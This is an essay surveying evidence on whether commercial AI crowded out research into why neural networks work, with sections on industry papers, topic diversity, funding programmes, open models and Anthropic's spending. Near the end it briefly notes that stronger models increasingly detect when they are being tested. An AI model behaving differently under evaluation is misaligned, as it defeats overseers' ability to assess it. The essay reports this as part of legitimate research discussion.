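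According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a survey of the literature, Jurowetzki and colleagues followed 143,000 AI researchers through 1.7 million papers published between 2000 and 2021. They found that the longer researchers spent in industry, the less novel, less cited and less disruptive their papers became. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the older work it drew on.

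Another study seems to have found the opposite. Liang and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of conference papers and found that those by industrial teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited, according to a table of earlier research in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026). Both results can be true if companies hire people who are already unusually influential, and their work then becomes less influential but remains above average.

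Jurowetzki's result is some of the best evidence that science loses something when researchers move to industry, because it is based on following the same people over time. It is weaker evidence that these researchers do less work on why techniques succeed. Researchers in companies may do original work that their employers do not let them publish, and the data would not distinguish this from a drop in original work. Novelty is also a poor measure of explanatory research, since a careful experiment on why an old method works might not score as novel.

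### Computing power and access

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also compared the resources of industry and academia. Companies spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide in 2021, while American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. In image recognition, industry's models that year were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In Canada, academic demand for graphics processors on the public research network had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the network could meet only a fifth of that demand.

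Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out. Ahmed said that many of the researchers the team interviewed had given up lines of research because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete with industry. This is the most direct testimony of crowding out in AI, since the people who stopped gave the reason themselves, but the interviews don't show how many people stopped or what they did next. Ahmed's example was also about building large language models like GPT-4, not explaining them. Some academics who could not afford to build such models may have turned to explanation instead, since it can take less computing power. The MIT experiment on batch normalization, for example, needed only a small network.

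Industry has kept its lead in building models. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 models that Epoch AI classed as notable, and universities produced one. Epoch picks these models by hand, partly for setting records, so the list favours developers with the most computing power.

The change in access may matter more for explaining why models work. In 2020, about as many notable models were released with open training code as without it. In 2025, 80 of the 95 notable models were released without it, and only four had fully open code. Outsiders need to know how a model was trained to work out why it turned out as it did. In these cases, that information has become too valuable to share because the models succeeded, which supports the crowding-out argument's claim about access.

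### Companies publish less than they did

The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, according to Ahmed and his co-authors. Much of this work was done jointly with universities. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of papers written jointly by companies and universities was flat from 2010 to 2017, then rose until 2020 or 2021.

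*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined experimental papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that industry's share peaked between 2018 and 2021, then declined notably. Stanford HAI counted 19 industry papers among the hundred most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six among those of 2024. Google alone was named on seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must exclude work done jointly with universities. The list may also change, because recent papers have had little time to collect citations.

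*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry-funded papers have become less common at the top conferences, and suggests that companies may now put their research on their own websites instead. Companies may also be keeping more of it secret, much as American companies published less science after the 1980s. In either case, a study of conference papers will miss a growing part of what companies know, so a fall in the number of explanations they publish for why techniques work would not show that they had stopped looking for them.

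### Did research topics narrow?

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos made the best-known attempt to measure how the content of AI research changed. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where scientists share work before journals review it. They picked out the AI papers by category and vocabulary. A program then grouped words that tend to occur together into more than 500 topics.

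They measured diversity in three ways. The simplest, balance, looks at how evenly papers are spread over topics. If p is a topic's share of all papers, then:

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

The first measure calculates concentration by adding up the squares of each topic's share of papers. Four topics with a quarter of the papers each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one topic has 70% and the other three have 10% each, concentration rises to 0.52. The second measure also depends on how different the topics are, so a shift between two similar topics changes it little. The third is the sum of the differences between all the topics present, regardless of how many papers each topic has.

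Balance is a relative measure, so it can fall even when every topic grows. Suppose the four-topic field grows from 400 papers to 4,000, but each of the three small topics grows only from 100 papers to 400. The measure shows a loss of diversity, although every topic has at least four times as many papers. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that relative measures may underestimate the range of ideas a growing field explores.

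On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. In most versions of the third, it levelled off earlier. The results were broadly similar when the team used a different method to find topics and when they drew the same number of papers from each year. The boom therefore broadened AI research for its first five years, after which the broadening stopped.

Papers with a company author covered a narrower range of topics than papers without one. This held on every measure, in repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group, all published after 2015. Company papers were more often about advertising, recommendation systems and computer hardware, and less often about health, ethics or methods other than deep learning.

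The difference is less clear at the level of individual organisations. The team compared 188 of them, allowing for how much each one published, and ran 18 versions of the calculation. Companies were narrower by the usual statistical standard in only five of these. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft.

Klinger's team suspects that companies influence these universities. Papers with a company author received about 26 citations on average, against 14 for the rest, and most of that advantage remained after the team allowed for topic and year. About 60% of company papers also had a university co-author. But the universities and companies may have chosen the same topics because deep learning worked. The team calls its analysis descriptive and says it does not establish cause.

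The findings are inconclusive on whether research into why methods work was crowded out. They cover papers' topics, and a paper on image recognition may try to explain a method or only to improve it. If everyone works on deep learning, more people could be trying to explain it, even if there are fewer alternatives to it.

### What influential papers value

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined researchers' stated aims more directly. The team took the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality the papers presented as desirable.

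| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working on new data) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. The six values these papers most often appealed to were performance, generalization, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work, and novelty. Understanding why a method works was not among the six. Over the same ten years, the share of these papers with a company author rose from 24% to 55%. Counting funding as well, 79% of the later papers had some tie to a company.

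The two findings may be connected. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* quotes the team's claim that the dominant values may serve large technology companies and suppress other values. The counts can't confirm this, because they cover all 100 papers together and don't compare the values in company papers with those in university papers. Academic reviewers were also rewarding record scores, as the dispute over alchemy showed, and a paper that emphasizes performance can also explain why a technique works.

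The method depends on judgement, so two people read 40% of the papers independently. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a sentence expressed a given value, but only moderately on which values a whole paper contained. The most-cited papers are also not typical. They show what the field admired, and an explanation that few people cited would not be among them.

### What company researchers study

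In safety research, we might expect profit to drive out work that does not sell. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. The model sorted these into eight groups, one of which was interpretability and transparency.

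The universities produced 795 of the safety papers and the companies 383. But safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers, 16% compared with 12% for the universities, after Strauss and colleagues adjusted for how many of a paper's authors worked at each institution. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety papers than any of the universities.

This contradicts the simplest version of crowding out, in which companies leave such research to others. But the result depends heavily on the study's definitions. The companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which the study defines broadly enough to include making a model helpful and functional. A paper about making a chatbot follow instructions better could therefore count as safety research and also be product development. Only some of the research counted this way would explain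 why a technique works.

Strauss's team was more concerned about what happens after a model goes on sale. They found that papers on subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They found eight company papers on misinformation and 53 from universities. They blame a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from future models, and also commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that could be used against it in court.

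Commercial incentives cannot be the whole reason, because universities also published few papers on these subjects. A likelier cause at universities is lack of access to usage data, since only the companies can see how millions of people use their models, and they rarely share the records.

The study also found that several institutions published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back papers for competitive reasons. Company secrecy does not explain the declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

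The program assigned each paper to only one group, based only on its title and abstract. The team did not collect papers from Meta's website, and the final version of one of OpenAI's most influential papers, with about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from the data. These problems affect the exact percentages more than the general pattern.

### Better tests from biology

Nobody can observe how AI research would have developed without the boom. Commercial interests have been involved in biology for longer, and economists have found better ways to isolate their effects on research there.

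In a 2009 study, Pierre Azoulay, Waverly Ding and Toby Stuart examined the careers of 3,862 academic life scientists to see whether those who took out patents neglected basic research, as many people feared. Scientists often patent when their research is already going well, so they estimated each person's chance of patenting from his or her earlier record, and weighted the data so that those who patented and those who did not had similar records beforehand. Scientists who patented went on to publish more papers, with little change in quality, but there were signs that their work shifted towards questions of commercial interest.

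Jerry and Marie Thursby studied American science and engineering professors in the 1980s and 1990s, when universities were encouraging them to license their discoveries. Many more professors were reporting inventions by the end of the period, but the balance between basic and applied research in their publications hardly changed.

Both studies are evidence against the idea that commercial activity automatically displaces basic research. They may not apply well to AI, because a professor with a patent usually keeps a university job and the freedom to publish, while someone who joins an AI company may lose both. Azoulay's team also noticed a shift in topics, which is closer to what critics of industry fear in AI and would not show up in a count of papers.

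The clearest evidence of harm concerns access to research materials. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to two technologies for engineering mice. One produced mice prone to cancer, and the other let researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont's terms limited how scientists could share the mice and gave the company a claim on later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that made access much cheaper and easier for academics.

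Fiona Murray and her colleagues compared research that built on these mice with research on other engineered mice that the agreements did not cover. Individual scientists had not chosen when the rules would change, so any later difference was probably due to the agreements. Research on the newly accessible mice increased and covered a wider range of questions. Much of the increase came from scientists and institutions that had not used these mice before. DuPont's restrictions had evidently been preventing research that people wanted to do.

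The closest equivalent in AI would be a company releasing a model's weights, training code and data after keeping them private. If the mouse case is a guide, outsiders would then study the model in ways the company had not. But the effect could be smaller for the largest models. A laboratory can breed its own mice cheaply once it has permission, whereas retraining a large model to test an explanation would still cost more than most universities can afford.

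## Who pays for research into why AI works

Researchers outside the AI companies who want to explain neural networks are short of time, computing power and access to the best models. Governments and charities have paid for some of each since 2017. Most of their grants last five years or less, and the sums are small by the industry's standards.

### DARPA's programme on explainable AI

In 2015 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began planning a programme on software that could explain its own decisions. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the aim as AI systems that people can understand and "appropriately trust". The typical user would be an intelligence analyst who needs to know why the software recommends a closer look at some activity.

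The programme's managers thought AI's success had partly caused the problem. Early AI programs reasoned in logical steps that they could print out for a person to read, but they were expensive to build and broke down outside simple settings. Programs that learned their own representations of the world worked far better, but people couldn't read their reasoning.

Research ran from May 2017 to 2021. The press reported a budget of around $70 million. Eleven teams built systems, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. The teams had 18 months to produce a demonstration and another 30 months for comparative tests.

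One of the best results came from MIT, where David Bau and his colleagues studied a network that generates pictures. They looked for units that were active wherever a certain kind of object appeared. When they switched off the units for trees, the trees disappeared from the picture and the network filled in what might have been behind them. Switching on the units for doors added a door to a building but usually not to the sky, so the network had evidently learned something about where doors belong.

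The teams also tested explanations on about 12,700 people. DARPA had assumed that making a system explainable would sacrifice some accuracy, but some teams found that training a system to explain itself made it more accurate. The psychology team failed to turn theories of explanation into a working computer model, so it described the process instead. DARPA also dropped its plan to test every system on the same few problems. That let the teams explore more widely, but it must have made their results harder to compare.

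Most of the research DARPA funded was on why a system had given a particular answer and whether the explanation helped the person using it. An analyst can get a good explanation of an answer even if nobody knows why training works. Little of DARPA's money, then, went to the science of deep learning.

### Grants for theory

The Simons Foundation's *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?* describes one puzzle theorists wanted to solve. A deep network often has more weights than training examples, so it could memorise the examples and fail on anything new, yet it usually does well on new data.

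In 2020 the Simons Foundation, a charity that supports mathematics and basic science, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) jointly funded two teams to study why AI works. Each team received $10 million over five years. Peter Bartlett of Berkeley led one of them, and in 2021 he and two colleagues published a long review with a possible explanation of how a network can memorise errors in its data and still predict well. A curve can pass through a hundred slightly wrong measurements by following the true trend and adding a very narrow spike at each point. New points almost never land on a spike, so memorising the errors does little harm. Bartlett and others call this benign overfitting. They have proved that it happens in some simple models, but it is unclear how much it explains about large networks. The grant helped to develop the idea, which Bartlett had already published in 2019.

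The NSF also gave $20 million over five years to an institute for AI and fundamental interactions, which MIT has led since 2020. In 2022 some of its researchers helped explain a strange result from OpenAI. A small network trained on part of an arithmetic table had quickly memorised those examples, failed on the rest of the table for a long time, and then suddenly got it right. They found that the network improved when it arranged its internal representation of the numbers in an orderly pattern, such as a circle. Its hyperparameters determined whether this happened early, late or never. Much of the institute's work uses AI to do physics, however, so only part of the $20 million paid for research into why AI works.

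In 2025 the Simons Foundation started a collaboration on the physics of learning, led by Surya Ganguli of Stanford. The foundation usually gives such groups up to $2 million a year for four years. It had previously supported Ganguli through a collaboration on the brain. By 2019 he and his colleagues had shown mathematically that a very simple network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first, learns the noise last. That would explain why too much training makes a network worse on new data. They also trained a deep network to respond to pictures as a salamander's retina does, and its internal computations matched models that neuroscientists had already developed.

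Foundations can also employ theorists directly. Of the 14 people who wrote Simon and colleagues' 2026 paper on a coming theory of deep learning, three list as their employer the Flatiron Institute, which the Simons Foundation runs in New York, and one lists the Astera Institute, another non-profit. Only Simon lists a company, Imbue, and he also lists Berkeley. The rest are at universities. One paper is a small sample, and the list does not show who paid for each person's research, since professors can take company grants. Still, it suggests that this kind of theory depends heavily on universities and charities.

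Theory grants of this kind give researchers more time than DARPA did and don't require a working product. They do less to meet the need for computing power. Theorists can learn a lot from small networks, but Simon and colleagues want a theory that predicts how large networks behave, and it has to be tested on large networks.

### Safety grants and the demand for quick results

Other funders pay for research into why AI works because they hope it will make AI safer. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest. In 2021 and 2022 it recommended about $20 million for Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory in Berkeley.

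In 2022 researchers at Redwood published one of the most detailed explanations of a language model's behavior. They gave GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". They traced this completion to 26 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one word to another. Together, these heads produce the answer in roughly three steps.

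1. Some heads notice that "John" appears twice.
2. Others use that information to turn attention away from "John".
3. A last group copies the remaining name into the answer.

The model was small and the task very narrow, but the explanation still took a lot of work. Redwood later moved most of its effort to preventing harm from models that nobody fully understands. It had no product to sell, so this is another sign that researchers can abandon the search for a full explanation even without commercial pressure.

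In February 2025 the same funder invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over the next five months. Its 21 topics included interpretability and some theory of how networks learn. That month, Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety and arranged computing power for some of them.

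The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. By February 2026, when it announced its first 60 projects, the fund had grown to £27 million. Other governments, charities and companies also contributed, including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and the topics include interpretability, learning theory and the mathematics of computation. It is too early to expect much from projects that began in 2026. The institute chooses the projects, but researchers may still hesitate to criticise a company that helped fund their work.

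Funders of this kind can demand quick results, just as companies do. DARPA's teams had to show something after 18 months, and a funder that expects dangerous AI within a few years has good reason to want an answer before then. A doctorate takes about five years, and a student with funding for only one or two will probably choose a problem that is sure to yield a paper.

I don't think

 the objection is decisive, because a short grant can be the right way to start a project that someone else continues, and Redwood's explanation of GPT-2 Small took well under five years. But it does mean that safety funding is a poor substitute for the theory grants. NACA, by comparison, had an annual budget for 43 years, and its engineers could come back to the cowling when their first results stopped making sense.

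### Open models and shared computers

Money for salaries doesn't help researchers much if they have no model to study. Several companies publish their models' weights, but they rarely publish the training data.

EleutherAI, a non-profit group that began as an online community of volunteers, released Pythia in 2023 to fill this gap. Pythia consists of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI published the training text and saved 154 copies of each model during training. It also trained the models on text in the same order, so researchers can compare a small model and a large one at the same point in training.

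EleutherAI used its Pythia models to study memorisation. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, which is a problem if a passage contains private information. The researchers found that the order of the training data made almost no difference to what the models memorised, so engineers would gain little by putting sensitive text at the beginning. Testing this properly required knowing what data the models were trained on, and in what order.

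The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, does something similar with newer and larger models called OLMo. It released the first in 2024, along with its training data, training code and copies of the model saved during training. In 2025 it added a tool that takes a model's answer and finds, within seconds, passages in the training data that contain the same words. A match shows that the model was trained on those words, but doesn't prove that this is why it produced them.

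Open models are expensive to train. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million over five years to build open models for science, with each paying about half. Nvidia stands to gain from this, since people who train or run open models usually buy its chips.

Even a published model may be too big for a university to run. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In 2024 the NSF gave $9 million to a group at Northeastern University to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs such models on shared computers. David Bau, who had worked on the picture generator at MIT, leads it. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop and sends it to the shared computers,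 which run the model, record or change its activations, and return the results. Many people can use one copy of the model at once.

The fabric does for large models roughly what NACA's wind tunnels did for aircraft. So far, it has mainly produced the service itself and the software for using it. It cannot supply information that a model's owner has withheld, so someone who studies Llama there still does not know exactly what data Llama was trained on.

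### What has ended and what has been added

DARPA's programme is over, and the two theory teams finished their five years in 2025. The institute at MIT came up for renewal that year. The Simons collaboration should run until 2029 and the NSF's agreement with Nvidia until 2030.

The NSF wholly or partly funded four of these arrangements, which makes them vulnerable to American politics. In 2025 it cancelled more than a thousand grants in various fields, and the White House proposed cutting its budget for the following year by 57%. Congress instead approved about $8.75 billion, slightly less than before. But even a threatened cut can do damage, because students choosing a subject cannot know whether the money will last.

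### Next to one company's budget

Anthropic had to disclose its costs when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to R&D World, it spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of the year, more than the drug companies Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer. That is about $2.2 million an hour. The table shows how long Anthropic would take to spend each outside programme's amount at that rate.

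| Programme | Money | Hours of Anthropic's R&D |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's explainable AI | about $70 million | 31 |
| NSF and Simons theory teams | $20 million | 9 |
| NSF institute at MIT, first five years | $20 million | 9 |
| Simons physics of learning | about $8 million | 4 |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | 16 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 safety projects | $10 million | 4 |
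| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | $40 million | 18 |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million | 4 |
| NSF and Nvidia open models | $152 million | 68 |

All nine together come to about $365 million, or just under a week. The list leaves out many other grants, including most of what Coefficient Giving has spent, but a few more days would not change the comparison much. In February 2026, investors put more into one company, Goodfire, than any programme in the table received except the last.

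The comparison is unfair in one respect, because most of Anthropic's research is meant to build better models and needs far more computing power than theory does. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's computing bill for the same six months, including the cost of serving customers. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), the bill was $433 million in all of 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was nearly $10 billion. A grant fixed in 2023 would therefore buy a much smaller fraction of the computing power a leading company uses now.

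Anthropic also estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI systems carried out themselves used twice as much. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company tracks these shares because they show where a developer is putting its effort.

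Six per cent of $9.74 billion is about $580 million in six months, more than the nine outside programmes will spend over several years. This estimate is rough because one week may not be typical, the share of computing may differ from the share of money, and safety work includes a lot of testing that doesn't explain why AI works. Still, Anthropic could easily be spending more on interpretability than all the public programmes combined, though interpretability is a tiny part of its work.

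Some of the charitable money comes from the same success. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's funds, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Schmidt made his money at Google. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive lists, among the company's costly acts for safety, a recent contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, it is worth tens of billions of dollars, and a small part of it could pay for every programme in the table many times over. It is unclear whether any of it will go to explaining neural networks.

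### Access to the strongest models

More money would buy outside researchers time and computing power, but it would not let them examine the strongest models, whose owners keep the weights private. Findings from open models may often carry over to these models, but a smaller open model might not show some of the behaviour that most needs explaining. The ability to detect a test, for example, has become more common as models have improved.

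Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that independent evaluators from several organisations will work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They will check safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of computing that goes to safety. This work is closer to auditing than to research, and an auditor can confirm that a model misbehaved without finding out why. Still, the plan shows that a company can give outsiders such access without publishing its weights. A similar arrangement for university scientists, with a right to publish what they find, would deal with a problem that none of the grants has addressed.
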